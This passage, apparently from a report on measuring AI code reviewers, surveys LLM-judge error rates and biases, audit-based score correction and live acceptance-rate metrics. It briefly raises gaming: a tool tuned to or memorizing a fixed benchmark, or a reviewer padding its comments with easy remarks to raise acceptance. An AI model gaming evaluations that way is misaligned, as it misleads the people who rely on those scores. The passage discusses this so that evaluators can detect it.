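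Results from *CR-Bench-v2* suggest that good judges wrongly accept fewer than 5% of pairings between a review comment and a known bug. When told to critique its own reviews, GPT-5.2 posted about 1,600 comments on 174 pull requests, or about nine on each. If a judge had wrongly accepted 5% of the pairings independently, it would have credited GPT-5.2 with about 38% of the known bugs even if the model had found none. The three judges credited it with 32% to 35%, and it presumably did find some. But with even a 1% error rate, a judge would count about 9% of missed bugs as found.

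### Judging code without an answer key

A judge has to understand the code to decide whether an unmatched finding is true. Researchers have tested this ability on programming tasks, where running the code shows which answers are right.

*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on 5,352 pairs of answers to programming problems. Only one answer in each pair was correct, and the model had to pick it without running any code. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Most models that don't reason at length before answering scored below 60%, including several trained specifically as judges. All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better.

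Grading a review is harder in one respect, because a finding usually has no wrong alternative to compare it with. When Jiang and colleagues had ten models score each answer separately, from 1 to 5, both answers got the same score in about half of the pairs. Accuracy also depended on which model had written the code. Averaged over 12 judges, it was 79% for code by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 62% for code by Gemini 2.5 Pro, perhaps because Gemini's mistakes were subtler. Error rates measured on one tool's output may therefore be wrong for another's.

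Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, tested something closer to the judgement a review benchmark needs. They showed eight judges 1,405 Java functions and 1,281 Python functions, one at a time, each with a description of what it should do, and compared the verdicts with test results. GPT-4 Turbo, the best judge, had a kappa of only 0.21 on Java and 0.10 on Python. It accepted 72% of the correct Java functions, but also 50% of the wrong ones. At those rates, the share of functions it accepted could range only from 50%, if all were wrong, to 72%, if all were correct.

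The researchers then looked at 15 wrong acceptances and 15 wrong rejections by each judge. In 37% of the wrong acceptances, the judge had missed faulty behaviour, such as a missing check that the description asked for. In 32% it didn't know enough about the surrounding project, and in 27% the description was ambiguous. The most common cause of wrong rejections, at 33%, was that the judge criticized statements that weren't in the function or said something was missing when it was there. Another 19% came from misreading the code.

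Another test used two new versions of each of 332 functions that GPT-4 Turbo had correctly accepted. One version had a bug, and the other looked different but did the same thing. GPT-4 Turbo rejected at least 88% of the buggy versions. But it also rejected 21% of the harmless rewrites in Java and 36% in Python, so it may have rejected some of the buggy versions only because the code looked unusual.

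### When the prompt asks for an explanation

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found that a judge's errors depend on what else the prompt asks for. They collected over 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct solution and a buggy one, and asked five models whether each solution met the requirement. One prompt asked only for yes or no. Another also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and a fix. Here are the results for two of the models on HumanEval, a standard set of Python tasks:

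| What the prompt asks for | GPT-4o rejects correct code | GPT-4o accepts buggy code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejects correct code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepts buggy code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 26% | 2.4% | 26% | 2.4% |
| An explanation as well | 59% | 0% | 34% | 1.2% |
| An explanation and a fix | 73% | 0% | 36% | 0.6% |

Both models became stricter when asked for a fuller answer, but another model, Mistral Small, became more lenient on the same tasks when it had to explain its answer.

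The increase is surprising because people often ask a model for explanations to make it think more carefully. But the longest prompt asks for the verdict before the explanation, so the explanation can't have improved the verdict. It also asks for an explanation and a fix only if the answer is no, which may suggest that there is a fault to find. A prompt that asked for evidence before the verdict, whether yes or no, might avoid this.

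Jin and Chen sorted the reasons the models gave for 4,190 wrong rejections. In 48%, the model claimed the logic was faulty, often without an example that would show it. In 14% it added a requirement that wasn't in the description, in 13% it reported a boundary error that didn't exist, and in 12% it misread the description.

A judge that is too strict with code may accept too many false findings. If a model sees faults in correct code without any hint, it will probably confirm some invented issues when a finding describes a supposed fault and its location.

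### Judging against a written description

*ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a judgement closer to matching a finding with an answer key. Coding agents build whole programs, and an LLM checks whether each program follows explicit rules, such as a ban on certain libraries. The LLM's yes-or-no answers agreed with the majority vote of human annotators 85% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71.

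Those two figures imply that chance agreement was about 49%, so yes and no must have been about equally common. If one of the two answers had made up 90% of both the LLM's and the annotators' judgments, 85% agreement would have meant a kappa of only 0.18.

Judges do about as well or better at deciding whether review comments match, with a kappa of 0.71 to 0.87 in SWR-Bench and a weighted kappa of 0.67 to 0.73 in the test by Zheng and colleagues.

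### Measurements on review comments

How well an LLM judge agrees with humans about review comments depends heavily on the question. *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) compared GPT-5.1 with human annotators on 200 comments and found a kappa of 0.86 for comment type and 1.0 for civility. *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* reports similar results, with the lowest kappa, 0.64, for clarity. These are good scores, but a judge can often tell from the wording alone that a comment is a polite request to rename a variable, without working out whether the comment is correct.

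*CR-Bench-v2* tests harder judgements. Three judges graded the same comments by GPT-5.2, from a single pass over each pull request, under three prompts. Each cell shows the share of known bugs that the judge credited to GPT-5.2, followed by the share of its comments that the judge considered useful:

| Judge | Standard prompt | Strict prompt | Lenient prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% / 82% | 26% / 38% | 27% / 44% |
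| GPT-5.4 | 31% / 99% | 25% / 94% | 24% / 35% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29% / 78% | 22% / 41% | 26% / 15% |

The share of bugs found stays between 22% and 31%, while the share of useful comments ranges from 15% to 99%. Oddly, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek each rated fewer comments useful under the lenient prompt than under the other two. The lenient prompt tells the judge to be generous but, unlike the others, doesn't define noise, so each model had to use its own definition.

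Even the direction of a usefulness result can change. Self-critique lowered GPT-5.2's usefulness rate from 84% to 66% in the first version of CR-Bench but raised it from 82% to 90% in CR-Bench-v2, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge both times. Changes in the instructions for the reviewer or the judge may explain the reversal. Self-critique had a more consistent effect on known bugs. GPT-5.2 found more of them with self-critique in both versions, and under every judge and prompt in the second.

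The team also had three experts label 60 of GPT-5.2's comments as hits on the known bug, valid suggestions or noise. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreed with the majority on 43 of them (72%), with a 95% confidence interval of about 59% to 81%. Pairs of experts agreed with each other on only 48% to 75% of the comments. Most of the judge's mistakes were labelling hits as valid suggestions, which would make a reviewer's measured recall too low.

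CR-Bench-v2 also tests whether the judge could replace one of the three experts. The test leaves out each expert in turn and checks whether the judge agrees with the other two about as well as that expert does. Because experts are expensive, the test allows a margin in the judge's favor. With a margin of 0.2, or about 20 percentage points of agreement, the judge couldn't replace any of the experts. With 0.3 it could replace two, and the paper concludes that using it is statistically justified. A margin of 0.3 is large for a judge whose verdicts determine the benchmark's results.

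### Known biases

A judge's mistakes are most harmful when they favour some tools over others. Several studies have looked for features that affect a judge's verdict but are unrelated to whether the answer is right.

The order of the answers can affect a judge's verdict. Some judges in *CodeJudgeBench* were up to 14 percentage points more accurate when the correct answer came in one position rather than the other. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) had 13 judges predict which of two AI responses a developer had preferred, and showed them each pair in both orders. The published figures imply that Atla Selene 1 Mini, a model built for judging, gave the same valid answer both times in only about 30% of the chat comparisons. This bias can arise when the prompt lists many findings at once or asks which of two reviews is better, but not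 when a judge sees one finding and one entry from the key.

Even after Mittal and colleagues discarded the inconsistent answers, the best judges predicted only 56% to 68% of the developers' choices, depending on the type of task. This provides little evidence about how well judges assess matching or validity, because the developers were expressing a preference and neither response had to be wrong. It's more relevant to judges that rate how useful a comment is. Human annotators also had trouble, with their majority vote matching the developer's choice 67% to 83% of the time in a sample of 30 examples per task.

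The same study found eight criteria that judges weighed very differently from developers. In chats, for instance, judges preferred longer explanations of code, while developers preferred shorter ones. Length could also affect matching. If a long finding about the refund change mentioned timeouts, logging, retries and duplicate requests, a judge might match it to the double payment just because it mentioned duplicate requests, even if its main claim was false.

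A confident tone can also raise scores. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) made superficial changes to programs in five languages without changing what they did. Judges tended to rate the code more favourably if it contained authoritative statements, comments that praised it or longer variable names. The published version of *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also reports that variable names and misleading comments affected every judge. If judges react to findings in the same way, "Confirmed: this corrupts refund records" could get more credit than "This might corrupt refund records", although neither gives any evidence.

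In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) instead left the code unchanged and added 12 kinds of cue to the judge's prompt. When a GPT-based judge had to pick the better of two tests, a distracting passage lowered its accuracy from 77% to 63%. Several cues raised accuracy when they pointed to the right answer and lowered it when they pointed to the wrong one, so an average over both cases could hide a strong bias.

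There is less evidence that judges favour their own model family. In the 2025 study by Crupi and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo overrated its own code negligibly more than other models' code, and the other judges showed no such pattern. The researchers also report that all the judges underrated code written by people. But they had kept only human-written functions that passed the tests, so any mistake a judge made about whether one was correct would count as underrating.

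The results of *CR-Bench-v2* allow a rough check for judge bias on review comments. The GPT-5.4 judge credited GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini with finding 7% to 33% more known bugs than the Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge did. It also credited Gemma, a Google model, with 18% to 21% more, so it seems to have given more credit in general. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the benchmark's bug descriptions, which could be another source of bias, because a Claude judge might more easily match them to comments phrased the way a Claude model would phrase them.

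Judges can also give different verdicts on the same case in different runs. If this variation is random, much of it averages out over many findings. Suppose a judge departs from its usual verdict on a random 5% of findings in each run. Measured precision then varies between runs by about 0.7 percentage points (one standard deviation) with 1,000 findings, and by about 3 points with 50. Taking the majority verdict over several runs reduces this variation but can't remove a bias that every run shares.

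Sometimes a judge gives no usable verdict. Zhao and colleagues tested a general-purpose Qwen model that answered in the required format only about 44% of the time. If a benchmark counted each missing verdict as a "no", the judge's formatting failures would look like bugs the AI reviewer had missed.

### Human graders make mistakes too

These studies treat test results or human labels as the truth, but both can be wrong. Before Crupi and colleagues tested their judges, they checked the 460 programming problems they planned to use and discarded 86. In 59 cases the official solution failed the problem's tests, and in 27 an empty or trivial function passed them.

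OpenAI found similar problems in SWE-Bench Pro, which tests how well models change existing software. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended it as a replacement for an older benchmark, but the company withdrew that advice in July. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests reject correct solutions because they require details that the instructions don't mention, while others accept incomplete ones.

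An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, and OpenAI then had them reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents explored the code, ran the tests and studied failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced software engineers examined each task and escalated disagreements. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

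Those totals mean that the two reviews disagreed about at least 49 of the 286 tasks, so their kappa can't have been higher than 0.51. The engineers' labels for what was wrong with a task overlapped with the agents' in only 74% of cases. The engineers chose weak tests as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents for 4.1%. OpenAI takes this to mean that the agents' review was conservative, but the engineers may have been too quick to call a task broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share of broken tasks could be higher than 30%.

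Review findings are no easier to label. DoorDash found that its engineers misjudged findings on their own pull requests. If the people who check a judge are wrong 10% of the time, even a perfect judge will appear wrong 10% of the time, so a test of a judge needs a way to catch human errors.

### How to calibrate a judge

A benchmark builder can measure a judge's errors on a sample and correct the final score. This procedure would work for most of the benchmarks described so far:

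1. Choose the judge model and the prompt before seeing any tool's results, and don't change them afterwards.
2. Draw a random audit sample from the findings that the judge accepted and another from those that it rejected.
3. Have two people label each finding without seeing the judge's verdict, the other person's label or the name of the tool. If they disagree, a third person examines the code and, if possible, runs a test to settle the matter.
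4. Calculate separate error rates for matching and for validity.
5. Run judges from other model families on all the findings and have people resolve the cases on which they disagree.
6. Correct each score and calculate an interval for it.

Suppose a tool posts 1,000 findings, the judge accepts 400 as true, and people audit 100 accepted and 100 rejected ones. They confirm 64 of the accepted findings, and decide that 5 of the rejected ones were true after all. The estimated precision is

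0.4 × 0.64 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 29%

with a 95% interval of about 24% to 33%. Without the audit, the builder would have reported 40%, with an interval of 37% to 43%. That interval looks more exact, but it ignores the judge's errors.

The audited shares, 64% and 5%, apply only to this tool. If another tool had more true findings, a larger share of its accepted findings would be true, even with the same judge. The rates at which the judge accepts true findings and rejects false ones carry over to other tools more easily, so the builder could reuse the correction formula. But those rates can depend on which tool wrote the findings, so each tool should have at least a small audit of its own.

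Matching needs a separate audit because false matches can seem rarer than they are. Suppose the findings and the answer key form 2,000 pairs, the judge accepts 100 as matches, and people reject 40 of those. The judge has wrongly accepted only about 2% of the non-matching pairs, but 40% of its reported matches are false. People should therefore check every accepted match if they can. To find matches the judge overlooked, they can sample the issues it counted as missed by the tool and read all of the tool's findings on those pull requests.

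Human review is useful where judges disagree, because at least one judge must be wrong. But these cases are harder than average, so the builder should not add cases chosen this way to the random sample, as that would overstate the error rates. The random sample is still necessary to catch mistakes that all the judges might make, since those produce no disagreement.

The interval should also account for findings on the same pull request often being right or wrong together. *CR-Bench-v2* does this with a *bootstrap*. It draws 174 pull requests at random from its set of 174, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the score. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, GPT-5.2 with self-critique found 32% of the known bugs, with an interval of 26% to 39%. This interval doesn't account for the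 judge's errors. To include them, the builder can also redraw the audit sample in each repetition and apply the correction calculated from it.

A comparison of two tools should calculate the difference between them on the same pull requests in each repetition. In CR-Bench-v2, self-critique raised the share of known bugs that GPT-5.2 found by 3 to 6 percentage points, depending on the judge, but all three intervals included zero. For GPT-5-mini, the gain was 7 to 13 points, and all three intervals excluded zero.

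## What developers do with the comments

Once an AI reviewer is in use, a company can evaluate it without an answer key by checking whether authors change the code after its comments. The *acceptance rate* is the share of comments after which they do:

acceptance rate = comments followed by a change / comments posted

It costs little to compute, even for thousands of pull requests a day. The hard part is deciding which changes count.

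### From a comment to a code change

Suppose an AI reviewer comments on the line of the refund change that calls the gateway and warns of duplicate refunds. There are several ways to determine whether the author accepted the comment, and each can go wrong in both directions:

| Evidence of acceptance | Counts a comment it shouldn't | Misses a comment it should count |
|---|---|---|
| A thumbs up or a friendly reply | The author agrees but changes nothing | The author fixes the bug without reacting |
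| The thread is marked resolved | The author closes it to tidy the page | The author fixes the bug but leaves the thread open |
| The line changes later | The author only renames `gateway` | The author adds an idempotency key in another file |
| A model judges that a later change fixes the problem | The model accepts a partial fix | The model doesn't recognize an unusual fix |

*AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024) describes a Google tool that checks code against the company's best practices. Developers gave explicit feedback on only about 10% of the tool's comments, but they changed the code to resolve an estimated 40%.

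Thread status is available for more comments. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, studied 54,713 AI comments on open-source Python projects. People had marked 72.9% of GitHub Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. But developers had also accepted the feedback in 114 (24%) of the 470 discussions the researchers read under unresolved comments.

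ByteDance's "Outdated Rate" counts a comment as outdated if any line it flagged changes later. *BitsAI-CR* (2025), which describes the metric, acknowledges that this doesn't prove the comment caused the change. A changed line also doesn't prove that the problem is gone. In *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, Alenezi (2026) tested a similar rule on artificial histories of small Python programs. The rule marked the problem as resolved in 72.9% of the cases in which it was still present. Alenezi designed these histories to isolate such failures, so the rate in real projects may be much lower.

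In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 to check whether a comment made a specific suggestion and o3-mini to check whether later changes carried it out. On 150 comments that people had also labelled, this method identified the addressed ones with about 91% accuracy.

| Reviewer | Comments | File changed later | Comment addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
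| ChatGPT-CodeReview | 2,831 | 16% | 4.2% |
| code-review-gpt | 773 | 3% | 0.9% |
| ai-pr-reviewer (CodeRabbit) | 713 | 45% | 19.2% |
| ai-codereviewer | 169 | 50% | 6.5% |
| Humans | 1,166 | 89% | 60.0% |

Half of the files that ai-codereviewer commented on changed before the merge, but few of those changes were related to its comments. These are early tools, and several ran on models that are now very old.

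Even a perfect match between comment and fix doesn't show that the comment caused the fix, because a human reviewer may have made the same point or the author may have noticed the bug independently. A company could measure the comments' effect by withholding a random share of them. If authors fixed the problem after 40% of the posted comments and 15% of the withheld ones, the comments would account for only 25 of the 40 percentage points.

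### The Microsoft study

The line-change measure goes back at least to *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews* by Bosu, Greiler and Bird (2015), a study of human reviewers at Microsoft. Seven developers rated 145 comments on their own code and considered nearly 69% at least somewhat useful. The researchers noticed that useful comments were often followed by a change close to the commented lines. They labelled another 844 comments by hand and tested different distances. The best rule was to count a comment as useful if a change followed within one line of it. Of the comments that met this rule, 88% were useful, and the rule identified 78% of all useful comments.

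Bosu and colleagues combined this signal with others, such as the thread's status, in a classifier and ran it on 1.5 million comments from five Microsoft projects. The classifier rated 63% to 69% of each project's comments as useful. Nitpicks counted as useful because the developers thought fixing them helped long-term maintenance.

The 88% figure would be lower for a reviewer with worse comments. If two thirds of the comments in the Microsoft sample were useful, the published figures imply that about 21% of the useless ones also had a change within one line. If only 20% of an AI reviewer's comments were useful and the error rates were the same, the rule would count about 33% of its comments as accepted, and fewer than half of those would be useful. A reviewer with no useful comments would still have an acceptance rate of about 21%.

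An unanswered comment may also mean something different when an AI wrote it. At Microsoft, 88% of threads were useful when the author never replied, compared with 49% when the author did, because authors often made the change without replying. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), a study of 300 open-source projects, found that about 86% of conversations started by an AI reviewer ended without a reply. Its published figures imply that roughly 60% of these conversations about human-written code led to neither a reply nor a related change.

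### AI and human comments compared

Zhong and colleagues also compared suggestions that included replacement code. Projects adopted 56.5% of the 25,673 human suggestions and 16.6% of the 88,011 AI ones. A suggestion counted as adopted if someone changed the exact line, the new code shared more terms with the suggestion than with the original, and the change survived until the merge.

This standard is strict because a suggestion can fail even when it leads to a fix, as when an AI reviewer suggests an idempotency key and the developer removes the retry loop instead. The researchers read 383 rejected AI suggestions that someone had replied to. In 24.0% the developer had fixed the problem another way, and in 28.7% the suggestion was wrong. Human reviewers also included replacement code in only 21% of their conversations, compared with 57% for AI reviewers, so they may have saved it for cases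 where they were sure of the fix.

### Atlassian's evaluation

The gap was much smaller at Atlassian. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026) covers a year in which Atlassian's AI reviewer posted over 54,000 comments in more than 1,900 of the company's repositories. A comment counted as accepted if the author changed the commented lines and resolved the issue in the next commit. The acceptance rate was 38.7% for AI comments and 44.45% for human ones. Both rates come from 10 to 15 July 2025, not the full year.

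The comparison favours the AI reviewer because Atlassian's comment ranker had already removed comments that seemed unlikely to lead to a change. Nobody filtered the human comments, some of which were probably questions or praise.

The reviewer's acceptance rate is also much higher than its rate of agreement with human comments. The researchers ran it on 2,068 older code changes and looked for AI comments that were within ten lines of a human comment and similar in meaning. Of the generated comments, 4% matched and 40% didn't, and the filters presumably removed the rest. Grading against human comments would therefore give the reviewer a precision of about 9% (4 out of every 44 comments that passed the filters), even though authors act on more than a third of its comments.

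Pull requests with AI comments also moved faster:

| | With AI comments | Without AI comments |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 43,633 | 42,981 |
| Median time from opening to merge or build | 14.35 hours | 20.73 hours |
| Human comments per pull request | 2.87 | 4.45 |

The two groups may have differed in other ways, since pull requests weren't randomly assigned to get AI comments. To address this, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues also looked at weekly figures from a year before the wide rollout to 24 weeks after it. Both the time and the number of human comments fell significantly after the rollout. This is better evidence, but there was no comparison group, so other changes at the company around the same time could also explain the declines.

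The drop in human comments isn't necessarily an improvement. The AI reviewer posted about 2.1 comments per pull request. If one in eleven made a point that a human would have made, it replaced about 0.2 human comments per pull request, but the drop was 1.6. Much of the drop must have another cause, such as easier pull requests or less thorough human review.

A high acceptance rate doesn't guarantee faster work. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) covers an older tool at Beko, an appliance maker. Developers accepted 73.8% of its comments, but the average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes.

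Acceptance also depends on what a reviewer comments on. In a separate analysis of about 4,000 comments from internal projects, Atlassian found that developers resolved 36% to 43% of the AI reviewer's comments about readability, bugs and maintainability. They resolved a smaller share of its comments about design, which often require broader changes or more discussion. A company could therefore raise its reviewer's acceptance rate by having it stop commenting on design. The share of comments about bugs was 2.8 times as high for the AI reviewer as for human reviewers, who commented more on readability and slightly more on design.

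### OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures

Trębacz and colleagues report that developers change the code after 52.7% of the comments from OpenAI's reviewer. The rate is 53% on pull requests written by people and 46% on those written entirely by Codex. The researchers conclude that the reviewer works about equally well on both, which matters for safety because the same underlying model writes and reviews the Codex changes. But these rates can't show whether the model misses bugs in its own code, because it doesn't comment on bugs it misses. The seven-point difference could mean that the comments on AI-written code are worse, or that people care less about improving code they didn't write.

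Authors often use Codex to make these changes. If an author passes every comment to a coding agent without reading it, the acceptance rate measures how often the agent acts on them. In their study of what makes comments useful, Cynthia and colleagues avoided a version of this problem by excluding about 1,600 comments that AI agents had resolved.

Engineers may leave a false finding unmarked because they never read it or wrongly believed it, so the share marked incorrect can understate the share that are false. Anthropic reports that engineers mark under 1% of its reviewer's findings incorrect, and takes this as a sign that they largely agree with the reviewer. If they mark only one false finding in ten, a marked share of 1% means that 10% of findings are false. In the data that Cynthia and colleagues collected, only 6.7% of unresolved comments got any reply. If engineers marked false findings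 at that rate, the same 1% would mean that about 15% are false.

Anthropic also says the share of its pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced the reviewer. That shows how much more feedback developers get, but not how much of it is correct.

### What acceptance leaves out

DoorDash objects to using acceptance as the main measure of a reviewer. A reviewer can be right or wrong to comment, and right or wrong to stay silent:

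| | The reviewer comments | The reviewer is silent |
|---|---|---|
| There is a problem | Correct finding | Missed bug |
| There is no problem | False alarm | Justified silence |

Acceptance measures only the first column. A reviewer that misses nine bugs out of ten can have a perfect acceptance rate, and one that correctly posts nothing on a clean pull request gets no credit.

Even in the first column, the author's decision can be wrong. Like the engineers who labelled findings for DashBench, authors can accept weak claims, perhaps because a harmless change takes less time than an argument. They also reject correct findings because the change is urgent or the fix is too invasive. In Cynthia and colleagues' sample, developers called the suggestion incorrect in only 67 (19%) of the 356 discussions where they hadn't accepted the feedback. In others they postponed the fix, accepted a known trade-off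 or said that the design was intentional.

These problems can make the wrong reviewer score higher. In the refund example, an author can correct the misleading "retrying" message in a minute, but has to find out how the payment company treats repeated requests before fixing the duplicate refunds. Suppose two AI reviewers examine the same 20 pull requests, which contain 10 serious bugs. The *easy reviewer* posts 40 correct remarks about typos, names and log messages, and authors act on 36. The *careful reviewer* posts 16 findings: 8 serious bugs, 4 minor problems and 4 false alarms. Authors fix 6 of the serious bugs and postpone the other 2 because the fixes are large. They also fix 1 minor problem and make a needless change in response to 1 false alarm.

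| | Easy reviewer | Careful reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 36/40 = 90% | 8/16 = 50% |
| Precision | 40/40 = 100% | 12/16 = 75% |
| Serious bugs found | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Serious bugs fixed before merging | 0 | 6 |

The easy reviewer scores higher than the careful reviewer on acceptance and precision, even though it finds no serious bugs. The careful reviewer could raise its acceptance rate to 72% by adding 20 easy remarks, if authors acted on 18 of them. Counting the serious bugs that authors fix would rank the two correctly, but it would not show the bugs that both reviewers missed.

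### Checking live results against a fixed test

Live data still has advantages over a fixed benchmark. The pull requests are too recent for a model to have memorized, and developers' responses show which comments they find worth acting on. Cynthia and colleagues found that the best predictor of whether developers would resolve a comment was whether it included code they could apply directly, and that developers were less likely to act on long, complex comments. These findings help a company write better comments, although ready-to-apply code can also make a wrong suggestion easier to accept.

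Martian's live benchmark uses recent GitHub pull requests that AI reviewers have commented on. A language model extracts each suggestion from the review, lists what the developer fixed in later commits, and then matches the suggestions to the fixes. Precision is the share of suggestions that match a fix, much like an acceptance rate. Recall is the share of fixes that the reviewer had suggested.

This recall figure includes problems that the AI reviewer missed if a human reviewer or the author caught them after the review, but it leaves out bugs that nobody fixed. It is also partly circular, because each suggestion that an author accepts adds a fix to the list. If human reviewers prompt four more fixes in each half of the earlier example, the easy reviewer gets credit for 36 of 40 fixes, a recall of 90%, and the careful reviewer for 8 of 12, or 67%, so the easy reviewer now wins on recall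 too. Martian's dashboard can filter results by severity, which would show that none of the easy reviewer's suggestions were serious.

The live benchmark also tests each tool on pull requests from the projects that use it, so one tool may get easier code or more cooperative authors than another. In the fixed benchmark, every tool reviews the same changes.

Martian suggests using each benchmark to check the other. If a tool does well on the fixed set but badly on live pull requests, it may have memorized the answers, or its developers may have tuned it to the test. If the reverse happens, the tool may be posting mostly easy remarks, or finding real problems that are missing from the fixed set's answer key. Someone then has to read a sample of its comments to find out which.
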